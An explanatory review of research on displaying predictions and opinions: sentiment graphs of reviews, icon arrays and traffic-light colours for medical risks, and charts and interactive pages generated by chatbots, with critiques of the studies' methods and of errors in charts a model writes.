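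All of these results concern perceived quality and understanding. The researchers didn't compare the formats on objective comprehension, for example by asking which hotel had the larger share of complaints about its staff. In 2021 they asked some questions about the system's content, but used them with attention checks to exclude careless participants. They left out anyone with fewer than 10 of 12 correct answers. If one format confused people more than the others, this could have removed some of the evidence.

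The system's records show a bigger difference in behaviour. About half of the participants could click to see the guests' comments behind a feature's percentages. In that group, 56% of people with a table and 50% with a bar chart did so, compared with 4% of people with text. Each format had fewer than 30 people, and the text may have made the link less noticeable or made people feel they already had the details. But if the pattern holds, a chart could both summarise the reviews and lead people to read them.

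Having these extra options improved people's ratings more clearly than the choice of format did. The average rating for explanation quality rose from 3.92 to 4.17, and for trust from 3.86 to 4.05. Fewer than half of the people who had the options used any of them, so some may have liked just knowing they could look further.

The closest comparison with a written summary comes from an earlier study by the same researchers and colleagues, described in the 2020 paper. People rated explanations with percentages of positive and negative opinions above a verbal summary without percentages. They also found the percentages more transparent than a single helpful review. But the percentages appeared in sentences, so the study tested numbers, not graphs, and it again measured participants' opinions of the explanations.

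Few studies have directly tested sentiment graphs against written summaries of the same reviews, and these hotel studies do not settle whether the graphs improve objective comprehension. A fair test would need questions about amounts ("What share of guests complained about the staff?") and about content ("What did the staff do wrong?"). Readers could answer only the first kind from a graph without comments.

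### Percentages in live products

Shoppers and news readers already use displays of this kind, including Amazon's AI-generated review highlights and the positive and negative percentages on Digg, a site that collects news stories. Such percentages are much less precise when they are based on few comments. If the comments were a random sample of everyone's opinions, 8 positive comments out of 10 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94% for the true share, while 400 out of 500 would give about 76% to 83%. These intervals don't account for labelling errors or for differences between people who choose to comment and those who don't.

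Splitting comments by feature leaves even fewer behind each percentage. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler's 2021 system used 5,210 ratings of 1,284 hotels, an average of about four per hotel, and divided opinions among ten features, so the percentage for a single feature could easily have come from one or two guests. Their 2020 displays printed the number of comments for each feature, which takes up little space and lets readers give less weight to a bar that represents three people.

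A sentiment graph based on many comments can still mislead if bots wrote them. Digg opened a public trial of its site in January 2026 and closed it two months later because it couldn't keep up with bots, Engadget reported in *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, admitted that the site's votes and comments couldn't be trusted.

A fairly small number of bots can change the percentage a sentiment graph shows. If 100 people each comment on a story and 40 of the comments are positive, the graph should show 40%. If 50 bots then each add a positive comment, it shows 60%, even if the model labels every comment correctly. The larger total of 150 comments would also make the percentage look slightly more reliable.

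## Icons and traffic-light colours for predicted risks

Designers have two main ways to show a predicted risk, such as a 14% chance of a stroke, with icons or colours. An icon array is a grid of symbols in which the marked share shows the probability, so readers see the whole group. A single icon or traffic-light colour shows only a category, such as "low" or "high". Most experiments on both come from research on how to explain medical risks to patients.

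### How an icon array shows 14%

The usual icon array has ten rows of ten icons. For a 14% risk, the software colours 14 icons and leaves 86 grey. If it fills the grid row by row, readers see one full row plus four icons and barely need to count. Small risks are harder to draw. A 0.4% risk needs either a grid of 1,000 icons or one partly coloured icon.

The grey figures affect how large the risk seems. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) is one of the *Making Numbers Meaningful* systematic reviews of ways to present health statistics. It found strong evidence that a risk seems larger when a picture shows only the people affected. Fourteen coloured figures alone would therefore seem to show a bigger risk than the same 14 among 86 grey ones.

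A risk also tends to seem smaller when shown as a full grid than as a number alone. The reviewers call this evidence strong as well, although only five of the nine findings on perceived size found this effect and the other four found no difference. Adding a full grid to a rate such as "14 in 100" didn't change how large the risk seemed. These findings can't show which format is most accurate, because there is no correct answer to how large a 14% risk should seem.

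### Remembering the number and getting the point

A patient might remember that their risk is 14% without knowing whether that is above average, or know that it is above average but forget the number. Psychologists call knowing the exact number "verbatim" knowledge and knowing the main point "gist" knowledge.

*Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* (Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman, 2021) tested ways of presenting uncertain risks with 1,300 people in the UK. Each person read a genetic report about a fictional woman with a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The report gave her risks as ranges, such as "about 2 to 5 out of 8 women" for ovarian cancer. One group saw only text. The other three also saw rows of eight icons, with the uncertain part of the range marked by arrows, a gradient or grey shading.

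| Average score | Text only | Text with icon array |
|---|---|---|
| Gist: breast cancer is more likely than ovarian cancer (out of 4) | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| Gist: the variant raises breast cancer risk (out of 4) | 3.10 | 3.21 |
| Gist: the variant raises ovarian cancer risk (out of 4) | 2.92 | 2.96 |
| Exact numbers (out of 8) | 3.15 | 3.75 |

The planned comparison of the four formats found no significant difference in gist. When the researchers combined the three kinds of array, people who saw an array did slightly better than the text group on the first two gist measures. The gain in exact recall was clearer, but people still earned less than half the points, even though any answer within the stated range counted as correct. When people gave the wrong number of women out of eight for the breast cancer risk, their number was too low 98% of the time.

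The arrays seemed to help people who hadn't finished upper secondary school the most, on two of the three gist measures. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating. Numeracy (skill with numbers) and health literacy predicted gist better than the presence of an array did.

Marking the uncertain range also had unintended effects. In an earlier interview, one person thought the grey figures were women who hadn't had treatment. People who saw arrows rated the breast cancer risk slightly higher than the text group did, perhaps because the uncertain figures were solid black. The trial didn't test whether people understood how uncertain the risk was, so it can't show which marking conveys uncertainty best.

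Other trials have found no gain in recall, or even a loss. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) compares five findings on adding a full icon array to numbers. Two showed that people answered questions about the risks better, two showed no difference and one showed worse recall. The last finding came from a trial with 121 male veterans. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* (Schulberg, Ferry and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial's design.

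### Icon arrays, bar graphs and words

In 2012, *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* reported that icon arrays appeared to have significant advantages over bar graphs and pie charts, but later trials suggest that this conclusion is too simple.

*Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* (Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 407 people to see one of the two formats. Both showed the risk of a major stroke or death five years after each of three treatments for a blocked neck artery. People then answered three questions, such as which treatment had the lowest chance of stroke. Of those shown icon arrays, 61% answered all three correctly, compared with 59% of those shown bar graphs, which isn't a significant difference.

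Readers' skill with numbers and graphs made a much bigger difference. The researchers had tested everyone on both and split them into those with a perfect score and those with at least one mistake. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| All three answers right | Icon array | Bar graph |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score on the skills test | 82% | 73% |
| At least one mistake on the skills test | 40% | 45% |

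The researchers found no significant difference between arrays and bars in either group, so the results don't show that arrays suit skilled readers and bars suit everyone else.

Both pictures had the numbers printed on them, so people could answer without reading the symbols. That may be why the format hardly mattered. When people saw the two pictures side by side, 66% preferred the bar graph, often because they found it easier to read. Some who preferred the array liked seeing the people who neither had a stroke nor died, whom the bar graph left out.

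In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 858 parents, pregnant women, partners and professionals in the UK to see risks as words, bar charts, pie charts, or arrays of 10 or 100 people or circles. In four questions, participants had to pick the larger of two risks. The 100-person array had the highest average score, 97.5%, but the next best format scored 95.8%, and the researchers reported no significance tests.

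The size of the array made the clearest difference. When the risks were 2 in 100 and 4 in 100, 15% of people with the 10-person array chose wrongly, compared with about 2% with the 100-person array. Each figure in the smaller array stands for 10 people in 100, so these risks appear as a fifth and two-fifths of one figure.

The 100-person array was also the favourite, with 36% of the votes, against 18% for words. But people who got none or two of the four numeracy questions right tended to prefer the 10-person array, although they compared risks less well with it. The survey provides little evidence about such readers, because 86% of participants had been to university.

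### Why the trials disagree

The best format depends on the task, as cognitive fit theory predicts. In one study that Ancker and colleagues review, people were best at finding the number of people affected when the numbers were in a table, but the table made it harder to identify differences between the numbers.

The reviewers also found moderate evidence that people can pick the largest risk more easily when an array groups its coloured figures than when it scatters them. Scattering is meant to show that nobody knows who will be affected, but it makes the total harder to judge. The arrangement didn't affect how large a risk seemed. In the BRCA1 trial, putting several arrays in a table instead of labelling each one separately improved exact recall slightly, from 3.61 to 3.89 points out of 8.

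Two good studies found that people remember a risk better when the icons are human figures rather than blocks, which the reviewers count as strong evidence. But the icon's shape didn't affect how large people thought the risk was, so a designer can use human figures without making the risk seem more serious.

Even similar studies sometimes conflict. One research group found that people answered questions better with icon arrays than with a table of numbers, then found the reverse in a similar study. The reviewers conclude that it isn't clear whether any type of graphic is best for finding or remembering a probability.

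Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, draw on 1,119 findings from 316 papers and conclude that no format is best for every situation. But they find strong support for pictures that show the whole group and for giving every risk out of the same total. A designer who shows a risk of 14 in 100 beside a second risk should therefore give the second risk out of 100 too.

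### Where amber turns to red

A traffic light is quicker to read than a risk score from 0 to 100 because it leaves out most of the information. For example, a display might show a patient's predicted risk as green for scores below 40, amber from 40 to just under 70, and red from 70 upwards.

| Scores compared | Difference | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| 41 and 69 | 28 points | Both amber |
| 69 and 71 | 2 points | Amber and red |

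The display shows no change for a patient whose score rises from 41 to 69 over a year, but it makes a patient whose score rises from 69 to 71 seem to have become much worse.

Model errors can have the same effect. If a patient's score should be 72 but the model is 5 points too low, the display shows 67 and turns amber. A score of 20 or 90 would keep its colour despite an error of that size. If the correct scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a fifth of patients are within 5 points of a cut-off. If the model then scores each patient 5 points too high or too low, with equal probability, half of that fifth, or about 10% of all patients, will get the wrong colour. The share would be larger if many patients scored close to 40 or 70.

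The cut-offs also contain a judgement about when a risk is worth acting on. If a treatment costs $C$ and always prevents a loss of $L$, it is worthwhile on average when the probability $p$ of that loss satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A 14% risk is too low to treat if the loss is five times the cost, which puts the cut-off at 20%, but high enough if the loss is ten times the cost, which puts it at 10%. A display with fixed cut-offs of 40% and 70% would show the risk as green in both cases. As with sorting ratings into positive and negative, the colour depends on the cut-offs someone chose.

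### The same 21% in four pictures

In *Improving bone mineral density reporting to patients with an illustration*, Edmonds, Cram and colleagues (2014) tested coloured categories with a risk just above a cut-off. The risk came from FRAX, an online calculator that uses 11 facts about a patient, such as age and smoking, to predict the probability of a major fracture within ten years. The researchers showed a risk of 21% to 142 people aged 50 or over, using four pictures in random order. US guidelines treated 20% or more as high, so the researchers counted only "high" as correct.

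| Picture | How people described the risk | Chose it as favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow with green, yellow and red bands | 72% said high | 17% |
| Rectangle with the same colours, on a scale up to 100% | 62% said high, 23% very high | 24% |
| Vertical bar with blended colours | 58% said moderate | 37% |
| 100 faces, 21 of them red and frowning | 75% said low | 22% |

The most popular picture misled most people about the category. The researchers think this was because its colour turned from orange to red slightly above the 20% line, so 21% still looked moderate. (The paper's discussion gives the share who said "moderate" as 44% instead of 58%, but either figure is large.)

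Not all of these people necessarily misunderstood their risk. A blended scale correctly shows that 21% is close to the border, and a patient at 19% would have been right to say "moderate". The faces had no category labels, and 79 of the 100 were smiling, so "low" was a reasonable description of the picture. But the faces didn't show that doctors considered 21% high enough to worry about.

This helps explain why icon arrays can do badly here and still have supporters. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how to communicate fracture risk, favours them because they improve people's understanding of proportions. A patient deciding about treatment may need to know both the proportion and how doctors interpret it.

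A labelled scale shows readers both the number and its category. Ancker and colleagues describe a study of cancer recurrence in which women classified a risk more accurately when it appeared on a number line inside a labelled category than when only a text label gave the category. However, a strong label can lead people to disregard the number. In another study they review, adding the probability made no difference to how people classified a test result once it was labelled "abnormal". Overall, the reviewers found only weak evidence that labels help people classify risks.

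Colours might also prompt people to act, but their effect is hard to isolate. A review by Schulberg and colleagues found that feedback from heart and artery scans had the biggest effect on health behaviour. It includes a Swedish trial with 3,175 people that used traffic-light colours to show plaque, the fatty build-up in arteries. But the people who saw the colours also got a picture based on their own ultrasound scan, an estimate of their arteries' age and a call from a nurse, so the trial can't show whether the colours contributed.

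### Icons without labels

The coloured pictures in the fracture study had the words "low", "moderate" and "high" beside the colours, so the results don't show that people would understand the colours alone. An icon without words is harder to interpret. Readers might immediately recognise an amber triangle next to a loan application as a warning, but not know whether it means that the applicant is a moderate risk, that the model is unsure, or that some information is missing.

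Icons can cause this kind of confusion even in carefully designed medical displays, as the grey figures did in the BRCA1 interviews. Faces add an emotional meaning that designers may not want. One person in the fracture study said, "I feel like a three year old."

A fair test of an icon would show it without its label and ask people to explain it in their own words. Multiple-choice questions can make an icon look clearer than it is. If 40% of people recognise an icon and the rest guess among four options, about 55% will choose the right answer. The question should also ask what the icon indicates about the prediction, because people could correctly answer "a warning triangle" without showing that they understand what it means.

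Printing "moderate risk" beside the triangle removes much of the ambiguity and helps readers who can't distinguish the colours. It doesn't solve the threshold problem, because the label changes at the same score as the colour.

### Using the medical findings for AI predictions

Some of these findings probably apply to AI predictions with little change, because telling 2 figures in 100 from 4 in 100 is the same visual task whether the numbers come from a hospital registry or a neural network. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* provides some evidence from outside medicine by applying the idea to betting. FRAX is a particularly close comparison, since it also turns facts about one person into a predicted probability.

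The medical trials by Scalia, Recchia, Bradley, Edmonds and their colleagues tested whether people could read or remember a displayed risk that was assumed to be correct. Users of an AI system may also need to decide whether to believe the prediction. The trials didn't test that, so they can't show whether an icon array reduces or increases overreliance.

An icon array is also only as reliable as the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives 1,000 hospital patients a 14% risk of an illness, and follow-up shows that 250 of them have it. An array of 100 figures would have had 14 coloured when it should have had 25, and readers couldn't have spotted the mistake from the picture. The grid of people might even make the wrong number more convincing, because it looks like a record of real patients.

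The traffic-light findings are harder to apply to AI scores. The 20% line for fractures came from treatment guidelines, whereas a company that displays AI scores may have chosen 40 and 70 because they divide the scale conveniently. The scores may not be probabilities either. If only 45% of the people who score 70 have the predicted problem, a red light at 70 doesn't mean what most readers would expect, and an array with 70 coloured figures would be wrong. Before choosing either display, a designer needs to check how often the predicted problem occurs at each score.

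## Diagrams and interactive charts in chatbot answers

A designer chooses the format of a risk icon or a SHAP chart in advance, and the software only fills in the values. Some chatbots now make a new chart, diagram or small interactive page for each question, so the language model determines the format as well as the content.

### How a question becomes a picture

The model doesn't produce these visuals pixel by pixel. It writes instructions, and the user's browser or app follows them. If someone asks how compound interest works, the model might write a short explanation and then something like this (an invented and much simplified example):

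```
chart: line
horizontal axis: years, from 0 to 30
vertical axis: 1000 * (1 + rate) ^ years
slider: rate, from 0% to 10%, starting at 5%
```

The browser draws the curve from the formula on the third line. When the user moves the slider from 5% to 8%, the browser can recalculate the whole curve without another reply from the model.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, determines from the question whether a visual would help, although users can also ask for a chart directly, according to Anthropic's *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork*. The company warns that Claude may not always produce a visual when the user expects one.

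The instructions differ between products. Claude writes HTML, the language of web pages, which allows almost any kind of picture. ChatGPT builds its visuals from a library of components, according to a briefing by its maker, OpenAI, reported in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026). A library limits the range of pictures, but programmers can test each component beforehand, so a slider, for example, is more likely to work. With either method, the model still supplies the numbers, labels and formulas.

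*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system at Google that answers each question with a complete web page. The system gives a model detailed instructions with examples, and tools for searching the web and generating images. Small programs then correct common faults in the page. When asked to explain fractals in depth, the system made a page with sliders for building a snowflake shape one stage at a time and a calculator for a fractal's dimension.

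Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, have the model plan the page before writing any code. It lists what the user needs, maps the screens the user might move between, and describes each part of the page as a finite state machine. This is a set of possible states plus a rule, $\delta$, for what happens next. For a pop-up glossary, one line of the rule would be

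$$\delta(\text{closed},\ \text{click}) = \text{open}$$

The model then writes several versions of the page and scores them out of 100 against criteria it generated for that question. For a question about quantum physics, the criteria included clarity and visual structure. The system revises the best version for up to five rounds, stopping early if a version scores at least 90. This can remove confusing layouts, but a formula that the model wrongly treats as correct could go uncorrected because the same kind of model assigns the scores.

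### The launches of 2026

Anthropic added visuals to Claude's ordinary replies in March 2026, as a test feature that is on by default. Anthropic says in *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* that the visuals are meant to help users understand the topic under discussion. The visuals change or disappear as the conversation moves on, unlike Claude's "artifacts", which are documents and tools that people can keep and share.

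OpenAI took a smaller step in the same month when it added "dynamic visual explanations" to ChatGPT. Çıtak (2026) reports in *New ChatGPT feature lets users interact with 70+ math formulas* that these let people change a variable, such as the temperature of a gas, and see a graph update. The first topics were mainly for high school and college students and included Ohm's law and compound interest, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now explains math and physics with interactive visualizations*.

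*The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models* (2026) is Google's announcement of the feature, dated 9 April 2026. In its example of the moon's orbit, users can change the initial velocity and the strength of gravity to see which values keep the orbit stable. Google's stated aim is again to help people understand a topic better. It had introduced a related "Generative Interface" with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025. Android Authority (2026) reports that the simulations reached accounts on Workspace, Google's service for organisations, in August.

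OpenAI released ChatGPT's broader version, Intelligent UI (user interface), on 7 October 2026 with the GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it can combine text, diagrams, comparisons and working tools such as bill splitters, and it can choose the format automatically, including a simple text answer when that works best. Paying users got the feature first, and the release to free users began the next day. At the briefing, product manager Aarush Selvan said the goal was to make "learning complex topics easier", Wheatley reports.

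All three companies therefore present the visuals partly or wholly as aids to understanding. Their announcements give examples but no results from tests of what people learned.

### What raters preferred

The research on generated pages provides more evidence about preference. Leviathan and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, and excluded eight. For each remaining prompt, they showed raters pairs of responses in different formats. Two raters judged each pair and could choose either response or neither.

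| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated page or formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Generated page or page made by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| Formatted text or plain text | 81.1% | 1.1% | 17.8% |

"Formatted text" is the usual chatbot answer, with headings, tables and emojis. Raters preferred the generated page to formatted text by a wide margin, and by an even wider one (90.5%) on a second set of prompts that all asked for information.

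In the last row, headings and tables were enough for formatted text to beat plain text 81.1% to 1.1%, so these raters responded strongly to presentation. This is a reason for caution, because a tidy layout can help people understand an answer or just make it look more professional, and the raters didn't take a quiz to test their understanding.

They also didn't have to wait, because the researchers had generated every page in advance. The comparison therefore left out speed, although a page often took a minute or two to make. Letting people use a page while the system was still building it cut the wait by about half. Someone who wants a recipe converted from four guests to six might well prefer a one-sentence answer right away to a better page a minute later.

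Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 100 questions written by Claude 3.7, ten on each of ten topics. They recruited 428 people, all regular chatbot users in the US with at least a bachelor's degree. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

| What the generated page competed with | Preferred the page | Preferred the alternative | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from Claude 3.7 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
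| Text from GPT-4o | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| A page Claude 3.7 made from a one-line instruction | 75% | 17% | 8% |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 72%, is the gap between 84% and 12% in the first row. That comparison was somewhat unfair to the text answers, because Claude's normal reply to 26% of the questions included an artifact, which the researchers removed. Claude might have written the remaining text differently if told it would stand alone. The GPT-4o comparison is probably a better guide to how generated pages compare with a well-written text answer.

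In the last row, both options were interactive pages. The carefully planned page beat the quickly made one by 58 percentage points, a larger margin than its 39-point lead over GPT-4o's text. The results show that these people preferred the output of one elaborate system, which is not enough to conclude that people prefer visuals in general. A chatbot that makes a mediocre diagram in a few seconds might not do as well against text.

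### Where text held its own

Chen and colleagues also asked about seven qualities. The generated page's largest lead over GPT-4o's text was on visual appeal (80% to 13%). Its lead was much smaller on how efficiently people could get their task done (54% to 41%) and how clearly the answer organised information (54% to 38%), the qualities that a company promising better understanding should care about most. These results are opinions, and the researchers did not measure how long people took to complete a task.

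People preferred the generated page in 93.8% of comparisons about data analysis and visualization, but in only 50% of those about advanced AI and machine learning. The researchers suggest that ordinary linear text remains effective for mathematical subjects. If so, generated pages may be less useful in products that promise to explain mathematics. But ten questions per topic is too few to be sure, and questions about building machine learning systems may have little in common with a student's question about geometry.

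The generated page also did slightly worse on short questions. It won 73% of the time when the question had fewer than 15 words and 80% when it was more detailed. The researchers think a short question sometimes needs only a short answer, and that a page full of buttons then gets in the way. One participant who preferred the chat format called the generated page "a somewhat complex and unfamiliar app".

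### Finding a faulty step in a solution

A more demanding test is whether a diagram helps people notice that a chatbot is wrong. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it was wrong, which step contained the mistake.

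One problem in the study asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long. In the graph version, each number from the question has its own box, and lines lead from the boxes to the results that depend on them. Lines run from the tile counts and tile size to the width, 5 feet, and the length, 10 feet, and from those to the area, 50 square feet. If a solution gave the width as 6 feet, the reader could trace that box back to the two numbers used to calculate it without searching through sentences.

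The researchers compared ordinary text with interactive versions of three formats, which were text, simplified code and the graph. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet tag the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, then combined the tagged version with a fixed template for each format. This kept the content the same across formats, including the mistakes, which came from an existing collection of solutions with deliberate errors.

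Each person used one format for ten solutions, nine of which were wrong. The results cover 125 people, after the researchers excluded four whose response times were unusually short or long.

| Format | Judged solutions correctly | Located the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
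| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats clearly beat ordinary text on both kinds of accuracy. It is tempting to credit the graph with the whole 19-point rise in locating the faulty step, from 66.1% to 85.2%. But the graph differed from ordinary text in several other ways, and the experiment had no graph without interactive features:

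| Located the faulty step | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.1% | 79.3% |
| Graph | Not tested | 85.2% |

Moving across the top row, where there is no graph, adds 13.2 points. Moving down the right-hand column, which introduces the graph, adds another 5.9, but the paper reports no significance test for that difference. It does compare how well people judged solutions correctly with the interactive formats, and found no statistically significant differences. The graph may have helped a little, but the published results can't confirm it.

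Even the 13.2-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of interactivity. All the interactive formats put the problem on the left and the solution on the right, listed the key numbers below the problem, and gave each quantity its own colour. Interactive text and the graph also let people step through the solution one stage at a time. Any of these features could have produced the gain. A printed page with a summary and matching colours might do nearly as well.

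Students became worse at spotting wrong answers in the earlier experiment, which coloured facts in a model's reasoning. The interactive text used similar colours but had the opposite result, perhaps because people saw one step at a time or had to name the faulty step. The two experiments also had very different mixes of right and wrong solutions.

That mix limits what the accuracy figures can show. Someone who marked all ten solutions "incorrect" would judge 90% of them correctly, which is better than the average in every group. A format that only made people more suspicious would look like an improvement. Locating the faulty step is a better measure, because people can't find the mistake through suspicion alone. But with one correct solution per person, the experiment provides little evidence of how often a graph would lead people to reject a good answer. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix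 to include nine types of error without tiring people.

There is little evidence that people worked faster with the interactive formats. The averages differ by a few seconds, while individual times varied by around 40 seconds, and no pairwise comparison was significant. The paper reports a significant overall difference in time, but it gives the same test result for time, judging solutions and locating errors ($H(3) = 13.12$, $p = 0.004$). Three different measures would rarely produce identical statistics, so at least two of the results are probably copying mistakes. The comparisons with ordinary text have their own figures and don't depend on these overall results.

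People rated the graph highest for understanding and overall satisfaction, and the code highest for engagement, but interactive text was the format they most wanted for studying mathematics in future.

The experiment also tested checking rather than learning. To find out whether the graph taught anyone how to work with areas, the researchers would have had to give people new problems later, without the graph. And because the graph displays a written solution, it can't show whether a model reached its answer by those steps. A neat chain of boxes might make an account that doesn't match the model's computation look more like a record of it.

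### Twenty answers in one diagram

A diagram can also summarise many answers to the same question. Users normally see only one of the many replies a chatbot could have given. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GROVE, a tool that merges many replies into a single graph. When they repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, the graph made it obvious that most of the characters had the first name Elara.

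GROVE starts by drawing each reply as a chain of words from left to right. It then merges words from different replies if they are the same or similar enough. For most words, the similarity score is

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity in meaning} - \frac{\text{distance between their positions}}{20}$$

and the default threshold is 0.5. If two words have a similarity of 0.9 and are two places apart, the score is 0.8 and GROVE merges them. If they are ten places apart, the score is 0.4 and they stay separate. Very common words such as "the" mean little by themselves, so GROVE compares the words on either side of them instead. Words that appear in more replies are larger.

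Merging can create sentences that the model never wrote. If "Zeus rules the sky" and "Poseidon rules the sea" are merged at "rules the", a reader could follow the lines from "Zeus" to "sea" and read "Zeus rules the sea". GROVE reduces this risk by drawing each reply as its own continuous line through the graph, but the reader still has to follow the right line.

Reif and colleagues ran three online experiments comparing the graph with a plain scrolling list of the same replies. Participants imagined they were designing a fantasy game and looked at descriptions of monsters and places. In the first experiment, they saw two sets of replies and judged which was more varied. In the second, they answered questions about one set of 20 replies, such as which name appeared most often. In the third, they compared 20 replies from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions such as which prompt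 had probably produced a given sentence.

| Task | People analysed | More accurate format | Average advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which set is more varied | 36 of 47 | Graph | 12 points (3 to 21) |
| Answer questions about one set | 26 of 44 | List | 5.7 points (1.5 to 9.8) |
| Find differences between two sets | 40 of 40 | List | 10 points (4 to 16) |

Each participant used both formats, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate groups. The second result is the weakest because it excludes 18 of the 44 participants, who ran out of time on one of the formats. If one format slowed people down more, excluding those participants could have hidden part of the difference.

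The first experiment has a different weakness. The researchers produced the two sets with slightly different temperatures, a setting that controls how readily a model picks less probable words, and counted the set with the higher temperature as more varied. This is true on average, but in any particular pair the other set might have varied more by chance, and a participant who noticed this would have been marked wrong. Such cases would add noise to the results for both formats and probably wouldn't favour the graph.

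In all three experiments, people tended to say that the graph gave them a better sense of the range of replies, but this impression matched their performance only in the first. In the other two, they answered more questions correctly with the list. Preferences were sharply split between the formats in the second experiment, and whether someone preferred the graph was not clearly related to how well they did with it.

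Some sets of replies don't suit a graph. GROVE works best when replies are short and similar in structure, such as several translations of one line of a poem. When the researchers used a high temperature to generate stories about Seattle, the lines separated early and rarely met again, leaving an unreadable tangle that showed only that the stories were different. Adding more replies can make the tangle worse, because each reply needs its own line.

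A readable graph can still miss things the model sometimes does. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer 5% of the time, the chance that it doesn't appear in 20 replies is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

### Why the task decides the result

Cognitive fit theory would predict these results. Variety is a property of the whole set of replies, and readers of a graph can see it in how widely the lines spread. Readers of a list have to remember earlier replies as they scroll, and one participant complained of having to "remember what you read 20 lines ago". But to answer a question about one sentence, readers need the sentence itself, which the graph has broken into pieces and mixed with pieces of 19 others.

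Finding a faulty step in a calculation depends partly on knowing which numbers each result comes from, which may be why the graph did well in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The graph would probably help less with a mistake in the wording, such as a solution that answers a slightly different question.

This creates a problem for chatbots that choose the format automatically, because the user's task isn't always clear from the question. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two hotels may want a general impression, which a bar chart could give, or may need to know whether either hotel will refund a cancelled booking. A chart of ratings would at first look like a good answer to the second person, but it wouldn't include the refund policy.

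In the studies by Leviathan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, the system made a page for every prompt, so the high preference scores don't show whether a model can choose text when text would be better. A test of that choice would need to include questions that text answers better and count how often the model adds a visual anyway. Until such a test is done, the safest design may be to keep the text available alongside any visual. About 80% of participants in Reif and colleagues' study of GROVE liked the idea of combining the graph with the list, but the study didn't test whether the combination improved accuracy.

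### When the model gets the chart wrong

A model can make the same factual mistake in a chart as in a sentence, but in a chart the mistake can affect many values. For example, a sentence saying that compound interest adds the same amount every year makes one false claim, which a reader can look up. In the chart, the model would write the formula as `1000 * (1 + rate * years)`, and the browser would use it for every year and every position of the slider.

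| Value of $1,000 after | Correct at 5% | Shown at 5% | Correct at 10% | Shown at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1,050 | $1,050 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| 2 years | $1,103 | $1,100 | $1,210 | $1,200 |
| 10 years | $1,629 | $1,500 | $2,594 | $2,000 |
| 30 years | $4,322 | $2,500 | $17,449 | $4,000 |

A reader who checks the first year by hand will find that the chart is right, but after 30 years at 10%, it shows less than a quarter of the correct amount. Moving the slider doesn't reveal the mistake, because every new line comes from the same wrong formula. The line is straight when it should curve upwards, but readers who need the chart probably don't know that.

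A wrong label causes a different problem. Suppose 80% of the comments about a hotel's rooms are favourable but only 40% of those about its staff are, and the model swaps the labels on the two bars. Both bars are the right length and nothing in the chart looks inconsistent, but the reader gets a false figure for both the rooms and the staff. The ranking is also reversed, so a manager might redecorate the rooms when the real problem is the staff.

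Charts also require more detail than sentences, which can cause problems even when the axes aren't misleading. A model can write that a drug's effect "wears off over several hours" without giving a figure for each hour. To draw the curve, it has to choose an exact value for every point, including those for which it has no good evidence. Diagrams can instead be less specific than sentences. An arrow between "stress" and "poor sleep" could mean that one causes the other, comes before it or merely tends to occur with it, whereas a sentence would need a verb to connect them.

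But an interactive chart lets people test it. A user who knows that money earns nothing at 0% can set the slider there and see whether the line is flat. This test catches some mistakes, but not the one in the table.

The error rates that Leviathan and colleagues report don't include mistakes of this kind. The researchers discuss errors as faults in a page's code, which may leave a blank space or a button that does nothing, but a chart with the wrong interest formula would still run. On the LMArena prompts, they found output errors in 60% of pages built with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29% of those built with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but none with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3. On the information-seeking prompts, the rate was 1% for Flash-Lite and zero for the other four.

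Newer models may still write faulty code sometimes, despite the error rates of zero. If each figure comes from the 92 prompts in the main comparison, a model with a true error rate of up to about 3% could still produce no errors. The researchers list occasional code errors as a limitation of their system.

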